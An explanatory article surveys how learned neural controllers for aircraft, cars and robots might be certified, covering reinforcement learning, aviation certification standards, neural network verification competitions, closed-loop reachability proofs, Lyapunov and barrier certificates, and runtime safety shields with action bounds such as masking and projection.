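# Certifying learned controllers through verified action bounds and runtime safety shields

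## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to certify one?

A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system such as an aircraft, a car or an insulin pump. It learns its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following a designer's equations. Learned controllers are appealing because they can perform tasks for which nobody knows how to write a good rule. But the controller is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as a rule, so an authority deciding whether it may operate near people learns little by inspecting them. Many engineers therefore propose to certify the safeguards around the network, namely limits on the commands it may issue and a monitor that overrides it when danger is close, though whether these are enough is disputed.

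### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with the commands it receives, determine what it does next. For a car driving straight towards a wall, distance and speed will do. Sensors measure the state, usually with some error. The controller turns the measurement into an action, such as a brake or throttle command, the plant responds, and the loop starts again, typically many times a second. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a survey of the field, write the loop in two lines:

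next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

sensor reading = h(state, measurement noise)

The function f describes the plant's dynamics. A disturbance is anything other than the controller's command that affects the plant's state, such as a gust of wind. The policy closes the feedback loop by mapping each sensor reading, or the state itself if sensors measure it directly, to the next action.

Classical design starts from f. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a body moving along a line with position p and velocity v, under a controller that sets the acceleration to −p − v. The proof that this controller keeps the body within bounds uses the energy-like quantity V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v². Under this controller, V falls at the rate 0.2p² + 2v², which is positive everywhere except at rest at the origin. A body that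 starts with V below 1 therefore keeps V below 1 forever, and inside that region its distance from the origin and its speed are both less than 1. An engineer can check this proof by hand, and the result holds for the real body if the equations describe it correctly.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such derivation. The training program lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and scores each step with a number called the reward. It then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Model-free methods, the most common kind for neural policies, never construct f. They estimate from sampled runs which small change to the weights would raise the expected total, make that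 change, and repeat. In their overview of what each family of methods guarantees about the finished controller, Schoellig and colleagues list this family's guarantee as "none intrinsic".

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle this way in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Its network receives 48 range readings, which locate the goal, an obstacle and several zones that could damage the cargo, and outputs a speed for each of two wheels. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step inside an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. In 1,000 test runs, it reached the goal before its energy ran out 60.2% of the time and hit the obstacle 7.56% of the time, which met the requirements of at least 60% and at most 10%.

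### Safety and performance

That example combines performance and safety in a single reward, although the rest of the subject keeps them separate. Performance is how well the plant does its job, which here means how often the vehicle arrives, how quickly, and how much energy it uses. Safety, in the strict sense that control engineers use, means that the plant never enters certain forbidden states. The specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, lists those states. In the example, a collision subtracts 10 points from the delivery vehicle's reward, but enough progress elsewhere can make up for the loss, so training discourages collisions without ruling them out. Designers can instead cap the expected penalty for violations, but individual crashes can still happen because the cap applies only to the average.

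A useful definition of safety must exclude not only forbidden states but also states from which the plant can no longer avoid them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but to stop in time it would have to brake at more than 160 times the acceleration of gravity, so it cannot avoid the collision. Which states to exclude therefore depends on how hard the car can brake.

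### Evidence that an authority will accept

Certification is a finding that a system conforms to a set of criteria for systems of its class. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from verification, validation and assurance. Verification checks the system against its written requirements, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system works as intended. A developer assembles the evidence, and an authority accepts or refuses it. For aircraft, that authority is a government agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

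Most of this evidence has traditionally been gathered before the system operates, an approach called design-time assurance. DO-178C, the governing document for airborne software, is based on traceability. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how each requirement leads to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) points out that every line of code must also trace back to a requirement that explains its presence.

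A trained network breaks the link between a requirement and the code that implements it. If a conventional program must "slow down before reaching the wall", a reviewer can point to the lines that make it do so. In a network, the training algorithm adjusted all the weights together to raise one overall score, and no particular weight makes the car slow down. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, judge it practically impossible to map weights to functions. They add that a second standard check, code coverage, loses most of its meaning. In a conventional program, coverage reveals branches that no test has run. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, so one randomly chosen test can run 100% of the code and leave almost all of the behaviour unexamined.

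DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level D does not require tracing down to the detailed design, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network that no longer learns in operation can meet every objective that applies at that level. This helps with an advisory display, but not with a controller whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

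EASA's March 2024 concept paper proposes to fill the gap with "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the training data were correct and representative, that the developer found and fixed errors in the learning process, and that the model performs adequately on inputs not used in training. That edition left reinforcement learning for later, and EASA (2026) released draft guidance covering it in June. Learning assurance still takes place at design time, but it relies on data and training records instead of traceable code.

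Run-time assurance instead uses a monitor that tracks the plant during operation and overrides the main controller whenever its command would lead to harm. Safety then depends on the monitor and the backup controller that takes over. Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was the pilot, and the system worked without a model of how he chose his commands. This is why run-time assurance appeals to people who want to use a neural network as the main controller.

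### Three things a certificate could cover

The most direct approach is to certify the policy itself. For the car, such a certificate would prove that the network brakes hard enough to stop short of the wall from every distance and speed in a declared range. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), for example, trains a controller together with a mathematical certificate of how the closed loop behaves, although the paper notes that exact verification methods have trouble with deeper networks and plants with many state variables.

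A certificate could instead cover the actions. An action bound is a limit on the commands a controller may issue, either fixed or dependent on the current state. The simplest version is a clamp. If the network outputs a wheel speed of 1.7 and the limit is 1, the clamp reduces the speed to 1. This takes a few lines of conventional code, which an engineer can trace, test and certify in the ordinary way, whatever the network computes. But the clamp only guarantees that commands stay within the limit. The delivery vehicle's wheel speeds had fixed limits throughout, and it still drove into the obstacle in about one run in thirteen.

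The remaining target is an envelope together with the mechanism that enforces it. A safe operating envelope is a set of states from which a known backup controller can keep the plant out of the forbidden states indefinitely. For the car, the backup controller is full braking. If the brakes can deliver a deceleration a, the car can stop within a distance d whenever its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad, and the envelope is the set of all distances and speeds that satisfy this inequality. A shield, often called a safety filter, is a runtime component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces or corrects it if it would take the car outside the envelope. The certificate then covers the envelope, the shield and the braking routine, but not the network, which may drive well or badly.

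### Distribution shift

All of these certificates hold under stated conditions, which can change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained, calibrated or proved for and those it meets in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) identifies five places where it can start: the situations in which a run begins, the sensing, the mechanism that carries out the policy, the plant's response to an action, and the reward. It warns that robustness to one does not establish robustness to another. In *Planning for Change* (2026), for instance, a robot that learns to move an object across a table with a single frictional surface can perform worse when the friction differs from that in training. The delivery vehicle faced a milder shift when the testers started it 0.2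 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle instead of at random. Its success rate fell to 57.6%, and its average time in unsafe zones rose from about 16 steps to more than 23, against a limit of 20. A shield is also vulnerable to distribution shift, because its envelope relies on an assumed braking distance, which can be too short on ice.

### Two positions

One school holds that certifying the shield makes the policy's internals irrelevant to safety. Hobbs and colleagues state that a verified shield keeps the system safe whichever controller it supervises, and that nobody has to repeat the verification when the controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that developers can use powerful, incompletely verified models without making every safety claim depend on the models being correct. There is some evidence that separating safety from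 task learning need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy that learns its task behind a filter, without being designed around it, can in the long run match one trained with the safety constraints in mind.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call this promise "separation" and show that it requires three conditions. The policy must have no path to the actuators except through the shield. The backup controller needs its own proof. The shield's guarantee must cover the whole set of actions it would admit, because checking proposals one at a time gives a dangerous action more chances to pass. Suppose a statistical check wrongly admits a dangerous action 5% of the time, and the planner proposes another action after each refusal. If every proposal is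 dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. Under the three conditions, they prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation that stays the same if the policy is replaced by any other, even a hostile one.

The opposing view is that the policy needs its own evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues ask for a documented argument at each of six stages, from the first safety requirements to deployment, and propose a shield only as a possible repair if the deployed vehicle shows faults. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that frequent corrections by a filter can conceal an unsafe policy from an operator who sees only the executed actions.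 Even Hobbs and colleagues, who argue for shields at length, write that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

The two schools can agree on every theorem and still disagree about what to certify. A limit like the one Wan and colleagues prove is a worst case that is the same for all policies. The accident rate below that limit may still depend on how often the policy drives the plant to the edge of the envelope and relies on the shield's sensors, model and brakes.

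## Can the learned policy itself be verified?

The most familiar way to gain confidence in a controller is to run it and count its failures. This works for faults that show up every few days. For aircraft functions whose failure could kill everyone on board, authorities commonly expect fewer than one such failure in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test for that long.

### The arithmetic of testing

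Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free record so long that a controller failing at rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to log that time, and a single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network produces a different controller, so the test hours have to be counted again from zero.

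*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), a study of how a neural flight controller could meet US military airworthiness criteria, puts the requirement at "hundreds of billions of hours", a figure it cites from earlier work and does not derive. Neither that total nor the result above is feasible, but the cited figure is roughly a hundred times larger. Requiring more confidence cannot explain the gap, because even 99.9999% confidence takes only about 14 billion hours. A stricter target rate could explain it, as could a separate test campaign for each of a hundred flight conditions.

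Simulation can supply enough test hours, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real one. Ten thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would get through 3 billion hours in about four months. If the simulator's model of gusts or icy runways is wrong, running more copies doesn't correct the error.

The same formula also limits more modest claims. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, simulated 4,000 runs of a spacecraft docking with another, using networks of several sizes. A network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons docked every time but broke the speed limit in 8% of runs, while one with two hidden layers of 64 was safe in every run. Even 4,000 runs without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about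 one run in 1,300 fails.

### Proving a property of one output

A proof covers every input in a range, including those that nobody thought to test. The developer writes a condition on the network's inputs and a condition that its outputs must then meet. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the first condition but produces an output that breaks the second. If the verifier shows that none exists, the proof is complete.

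Trying every input is impossible, so verifiers work with ranges. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with the interval it could lie in. Take a tiny network that slows a car when it drifts from the centre of its lane. The input x is the offset in metres, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The network has two hidden neurons, and each applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

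h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x)

The output, y = h₁ + h₂, is the speed reduction in metres per second, and the developer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals ignores the connection between h₁ and h₂ and puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. In fact y never exceeds 1, because the car cannot be left and right of centre at once, so one of the neurons is always at zero.

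The bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. Suppose the network subtracts 0.5 from y and applies a second pair of neurons of the same kind, so that z = ReLU(y − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − y). The true maximum of z is 0.5. Interval propagation starts from y between 0 and 2, bounds the two neurons by 1.5 and 0.5, and again gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is twice the true maximum after one pair of neurons and four times after two. A third pair, which subtracts 0.25 from z, makes the bound eight times the true maximum.

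A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these linear bounds, x cancels and the sum is exactly 1, which proves the property. The bounds are still approximate. At x = 0, the first neuron outputs 0 but its bound is 0.5, and such gaps accumulate in a large network.

Branching closes them. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, h₂ is zero throughout the right half and y is at most 1, and the left half mirrors it. In general the verifier picks a neuron whose input could have either sign, treats the two cases separately, recalculates the bounds in each, and continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. An exact solver can instead take the choice as a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with output h and an input s between l (negative)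 and u (positive), it imposes

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ ub, h ≤ s − l(1 − b)

These force h to equal s when b = 1 and zero when b = 0, which is exactly what ReLU does. Both approaches always reach an answer given enough time. But n undecided neurons can require checking 2ⁿ cases, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

For years the standard test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the encounter, scores five possible advisories, and chooses the one with the lowest score. A typical property is that when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". Ten properties published in 2017, four of them checked on all 45 networks, make 186 problems. At first,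 solving one took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 edition lists 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and uses exact solvers on smaller networks. It settled 94% of the problems, though its success varied widely:

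| Networks | Weights in each | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

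A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. All the problems for the largest network in the table were solved, partly because some of them let only a single pixel vary, but the winner failed on two in five of the problems for small transformers.

An authority would also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and the winner for 123. The claim of 200 proofs is hard to check because the designers of that problem set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, which usually expose a faulty verifier. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

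Rounding can also cast doubt on a proof, because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic while the onboard computer rounds at every step. An output very close to a limit can therefore land on the wrong side of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a known correct verdict, for testing tools that verify the program as it will run.

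### From one output to the closed loop

These proofs each cover a single pass through a network, but the plant's safety also depends on how it responds and on what the network does next from the new state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that analyse the whole loop, and one of its benchmarks, VerticalCAS, shows the difference. In this relative of ACAS Xu, a small network issues a climb or descent advisory every second, and the pilot responds with an acceleration from a permitted range. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending towards it, and must keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the next ten seconds.

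Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the network immediately advises the pilot to stop descending. If the pilot pulls up at 9.4 feet per second squared, the middle of the permitted range, the gap shrinks to about 103 feet and then grows. At 8.05, the weakest response allowed, the gap is below 98 feet after three seconds. The advisory is the same in both cases, so no property of the advisory alone distinguishes them. The pilot's response also affected the results when the tools covered the full range of starting heights. With the middle response, they proved safety for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the weakest response, only 19.5 was safe.

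The tools do this by reachability analysis. They start with a set of initial states, bound the commands the network could issue anywhere in that set, bound where those commands could take the plant before the next command, and repeat from the resulting set. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the property holds up to the last step. Overestimates compound, because a looser set of states gives looser bounds on the commands, which give a looser set at the next step. Splitting the initial set into small boxes and following each one separately reduces the overestimates but takes more computing time.

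In an easy case, three tools took 0.5 to 3.2 seconds to prove that a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. A quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller of three 64-neuron layers was much harder. The tool CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there over a five-second run. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and used 1,024 boxes, and a third tool succeeded only with a starting region a hundredth as wide in each dimension. For a pole balanced on a cart, the only successful proof covered less than 3% of the intended starting region. A spacecraft-docking controller with two layers of 256 neurons remains unsolved. Its simulated runs look stable, but in CORA's analysis the computed sets grow too large to be useful. No controller in the comparison has more than about a thousand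 neurons.

### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability proofs also stop after a few seconds of operation. A certificate function avoids this by turning a question about all future time into a question about one step. The energy-like quantity V that kept a body on a line within bounds was one example, known as a Lyapunov function. A related kind, the barrier function, shows that the plant never enters the forbidden states, and designers also use it to build shields. For plants that are too complicated for a hand-written function, researchers train a second network to be the certificate. Mandal and colleagues use one that proves both safety and arrival. It must satisfy three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

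- V is at most β at every initial state.
- V is at least α at every forbidden state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step under the policy lowers V by at least ε.

A plant that starts at or below β can therefore never reach α. Because V keeps falling and has a lower limit, the plant must eventually reach the goal. A network verifier can check these conditions with one copy of the controller, whereas following the spacecraft step by step would take a copy for each step. Docking took more than 50 steps on average for most of the simulated networks.

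If the policy is fixed, a valid certificate proves it safe, but failure to find one doesn't show whether the policy is dangerous or the certificate network is too small or badly trained. Many researchers therefore adjust both the policy and the certificate. Mandal and colleagues trained a spacecraft controller and a certificate together, used a verifier to find counterexamples, added nearby states to the training data, and repeated this until the verifier found no more or 12 hours had passed. The spacecraft model had four state variables, the controller two layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate two layers of 30. An ordinary certificate succeeded in one run, for the smallest starting region. When they built the right values for the goal and the forbidden states into the certificate, the method worked for starts up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. A chain of five certificates,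 each proving that the spacecraft reaches the region covered by the next, extended that to 11 metres, in as little as 5.7 hours.

They certified the retrained controller, not the one they began with. The unsolved benchmark above uses the same docking task, but with a fixed network more than ten times as wide and starting positions at least 70 metres out along each axis. The contrast suggests that designing a network for the proof makes as much difference as improving the verifier. A robot-navigation task in the closed-loop comparison also supports this. CORA took 412 seconds on a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds on one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

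All of these proofs require equations for the plant. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) considers a developer who can run the plant but does not know its equations. A monitor tracks the barrier function B during each run and estimates its rate of change by dividing the change between successive readings by the time between them. If B is falling too fast, the monitor issues a warning, which can come before the plant reaches a forbidden state. The states that triggered warnings become new training data for both the policy and the certificate, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. This improved the safety rate on two control tasks. The method can repair a policy but does not prove it safe, because the monitor checks the conditions only at states the plant visited.

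### What a proof of the policy adds

A shield's certificate does not establish how often the shield will have to act, but engineers can learn this from a closed-loop proof. If the proof shows that the car stays well inside its safe operating envelope from every declared starting state, the shield will never have to intervene as long as the model holds, and its sensors and brakes serve only as a backup. A proof for only some of the starting states still helps engineers identify where to expect interventions and where they might run the shield's checks less often.

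Direct verification also covers tasks for which no safe backup exists. A shield can make a car brake, but it has nothing to switch to when a neural network is the only available controller that can keep a badly damaged aircraft in the air. Yu and colleagues deliberately do not assume a backup policy. Avoiding forbidden states also doesn't guarantee that a controller completes its task. A spacecraft could satisfy any rule against collisions by drifting forever at a safe distance, but the certificates of Mandal and colleagues prove that it docks.

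Failed proofs are useful too. The 47 counterexamples for ACAS Xu are specific encounters that a developer can replay, inspect and train against.

### What stands in the way

Scale is the most obvious obstacle, mainly when verifying the controller in a closed loop. In 2023 Rowanhill and colleagues called direct verification of neural controllers "immature" and recommended run-time assurance for the near term. That judgement is out of date for a single pass through a network the size of ACAS Xu, but it still largely holds for the closed loop. Verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they have difficulty with a few hundred neurons that steer a spacecraft for 40 seconds.

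Nobody can write the specification for camera input, because there is no formula for, say, the set of images that contain a pedestrian. Faster computers will not solve this problem. Researchers usually prove only that small changes to one particular image do not change the network's answer. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, an indoor robot's camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof assumes that the answer to the original image was right, and it does not cover the next image.

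As a partial remedy for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining it to the controller gave a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools in the competition settled all 60 problems about this network. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce, but they don't cover any other images a real camera might produce, such as low sun on wet concrete.

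A proof about a learned policy applies to one set of weights, so any update voids it, whereas a verified shield stays verified when the policy changes. Repeating the ACAS Xu checks takes minutes, so a developer could run them after every change, but repeating a closed-loop proof can take an hour. A certificate may also need retraining, and each one in the docking study took between one and ten rounds of training and checking.

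The specification language that the competition adopted in 2026 may ease this, because it can express properties that relate two networks. A developer could in principle prove that the updated controller's commands never differ from the old one's by more than a small amount. If the original closed-loop proof had allowed for an error of that size, it would also apply to the updated controller.

Verifiers have also become easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in 2026. It settled 92% of the main problems, two points behind the winner, which builds on years of research.

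Closed-loop verification has improved much less. Sasaki and colleagues ran the same 12 benchmarks on the same hardware in 2025 and 2026. One tool, JuliaReach, became considerably faster, cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. But what the four tools could prove, refute or not decide barely changed.

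## What do limits on individual actions guarantee?

A clamp on the network's output avoids the analysis that makes closed-loop verification hard, and the clamp still holds after the developer retrains the network. The hard part is then proving that the permitted range is safe for the plant, even if the network outputs the worst command in that range at every moment.

### Fixed bounds

Besides clipping the size of a command, a designer can limit how quickly it changes. This rate limit protects actuators from sudden movements. In a limited-authority design, a conventional controller issues the main command, the network adds a correction, and the clamp applies only to the correction.

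Whether a fixed bound keeps a plant safe depends on how the plant behaves by itself. Three one-line plants show the possibilities. In each, a prime marks a rate of change per second, and a clamp holds the learned input u between −0.5 and 0.5. Take a tracking error e that shrinks without any help:

e' = −2e + u

When e is above 0.25, the term −2e is below −0.5, so the error falls even with the worst input. An error that starts at 1 is at most 0.25 + 0.75·exp(−2t) after t seconds, which is 0.252 after three seconds. The same argument works for negative errors, so the plant settles within 0.25 of its target whatever the network outputs. In general, if the error decays at rate k and the input is clamped to ±b, the plant settles within b/k of its target.

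Nothing pulls a plant back if its position simply changes at the speed that the network commands:

x' = u

The position can drift 5 units in 10 seconds and 50 units in 100 seconds. A clamp ten times tighter only makes the same drift take ten times as long.

The remaining plant moves away from zero by itself, as a pole balanced on its end does:

x' = 2x + u

Once x exceeds 0.25, the term 2x is larger than 0.5 and no permitted input can bring the plant back. From 0.26, x passes 1 in about 2.2 seconds even if the network applies the largest opposing input the clamp allows. The network can also cause this failure without exceeding the clamp, since a constant input of 0.5 takes x from zero to 0.25 in 0.35 seconds. Tightening the clamp to 0.25 halves the range from which the plant can recover.

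A rate limit can do similar harm. Suppose x is 0.1 and the input is 0.5. Switching immediately to −0.5 would save the plant, but if the input can change by only 1 unit per second, the reversal takes a second, and by then x is above 1.2.

A fixed bound can therefore keep a plant near its target indefinitely only if the plant is already stable, either by itself or because a conventional controller stabilizes it. Adding a controller that contributes −4x to the unstable plant gives x' = 2x − 4x + u = −2x + u, which is the equation of the shrinking error. But the actuator must now deliver both commands. If its total limit is still 0.5, the learned correction can use at most a third of that, about 0.17, which keeps x within about 0.083 of zero if it starts in that range.

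### A robust controller beside a network

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) applies a limited-authority design to a simulated drone. A conventional controller makes the tracking error decay, and the learned part corrects for mistakes in the aerodynamic model. The error equation has the same form as the stable one-line plant, with the learned correction and the model's mistakes as inputs. The network adjusts estimates of those mistakes, and conventional code keeps the estimates within fixed limits.

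Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, reverse the roles on a simulated F-18. Their network issues the main commands to the elevator, ailerons and rudder, within the limits of those surfaces, and a conventional controller supplies the correction. This sliding-mode controller combines the tracking error, its rate of change and its accumulated total into one number, s, and pushes s towards zero with a strength of at least ε. Because the learned command is bounded, its departure from an ideal command can push s the other way by at most some amount δ. Outside disturbances add at most d. The proof then needs only

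ε > δ + d

For example, if ε is 0.5, δ is 0.3 and d is 0.1, then s shrinks by at least 0.1 per second whatever the network commands.

In the spin-recovery runs, however, the correction was active only when the error in angle of attack, sideslip or bank exceeded 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. Inside that band its strength was zero, so the condition fails there. Sayyed and Sinha based the width of the band on observed errors, not on a proof. The proof also omits the limits on the control surfaces. If the network has already moved the rudder to its 30-degree stop, a correction in the same direction has no effect.

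Sayyed and Sinha simulated the combined controller from 1,000 random starting conditions, with angles of attack from −10 to 60 degrees and roll rates of up to 120 degrees per second. The final angle of attack was mostly within half a degree of the 20-degree target. The simulations did not vary the aerodynamics, and 1,000 runs are too few to rule out rare failures.

In the spin test, the sliding-mode controller alone reached the target angle of attack about 8 to 10 seconds later than either the network alone or the two combined. The network alone was fastest but made the control surfaces chatter rapidly. The combination was almost as fast and chattered much less. Adding the sliding-mode controller also steadied a network trained for only 10 million steps instead of 120 million. All of these results come from simulation with simplified actuators, and the fully trained network comes from a single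 training run.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A bound that varies with the state can hold even the drifting plant. The rule u ≤ 5 − x keeps x from ever passing 5, because the permitted speed falls to zero as x approaches it. The unstable plant needs a rule that forces the network to push back before it is too late. Suppose x must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. Alongside the clamp, an engineer can require

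−0.4 − 4x ≤ u ≤ 0.4 − 4x

At x = 0 the network may output any value from −0.4 to 0.4. The permitted range is −0.5 to 0 at x = 0.1 and −0.5 to −0.4 at x = 0.2. Every input in that last range gives x' ≤ 0, so the plant cannot cross the boundary as long as the rule applies continuously. A computer that checks only at intervals needs extra margin.

The same approach fails for a boundary at 0.3. Holding the plant there requires an input of −0.6, which the clamp blocks, so no permitted action would remain. A state-dependent bound must therefore be based on a safe operating envelope, which is much harder to compute for a real plant than in this example.

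### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose the unstable plant is at x = 0.1, where the permitted range is −0.5 to 0, and the policy would choose 0.3. Designers have three main ways to enforce the bound:

- Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the options are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the mask deletes the last two and scales up the probabilities of the rest to total 1. With a continuous range, it can squeeze the full range into the permitted one, which turns 0.3 into −0.1.
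- Replacement discards the 0.3 and substitutes a safe action unrelated to it, either a random one from the permitted range or the command of a backup controller.
- Projection substitutes the nearest permitted action, which here is 0.

Replacement, masking and projection all give the same guarantee if the permitted set is correct, but they need different amounts of information. Replacement needs a check on the proposed action and one safe alternative. Masking needs the whole permitted set, and projection has to solve an optimisation problem whenever a proposed action is unsafe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that small numerical errors could leave that problem without a solution, so projection also needs a fallback.

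They also affect training differently. Masking disturbs training least when the actions are discrete, because the policy tries only actions that the plant will execute. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work showing that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's weights directly, still converge with a mask. Masking continuous actions is harder. The mask that Krasowski and colleagues tested works only if the permitted set is a box with the same centre as the full range, so it can exclude many safe actions when the set of safe actions has another shape.

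With replacement, the policy proposes one action and the plant executes another, so the designer must decide which one the training program should credit with the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the network that estimates long-run reward, on the executed action. Experiments by Krasowski and colleagues support this for projection but not for replacement, where it reduced performance. Their explanation is that a replacement can be far from anything the policy would have chosen, while some algorithms are designed for training data that come only from the current policy.

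Projection can remove the signal a policy needs to improve. At x = 0.1, the proposals 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all become 0, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. The rewards therefore do not show that 0.1 is closer to being safe than 0.5. If the best action is −0.2, a policy that proposes 0.3 gets no signal to move towards it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. With several actuators, the signal disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the permitted set.

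They compare two ways of training with a projection. A designer can leave the algorithm unchanged and treat the projection as part of the plant. The critic then learns to rate all three proposals equally, although errors in its estimates may still give the policy a nonzero gradient. Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last layer of the policy and calculate the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one, which is zero for an unsafe proposal in this example. On the more complex of their four simulated tasks, several training runs of this second kind failed to converge when the policy was deterministic, meaning it always gives the same action in the same state.

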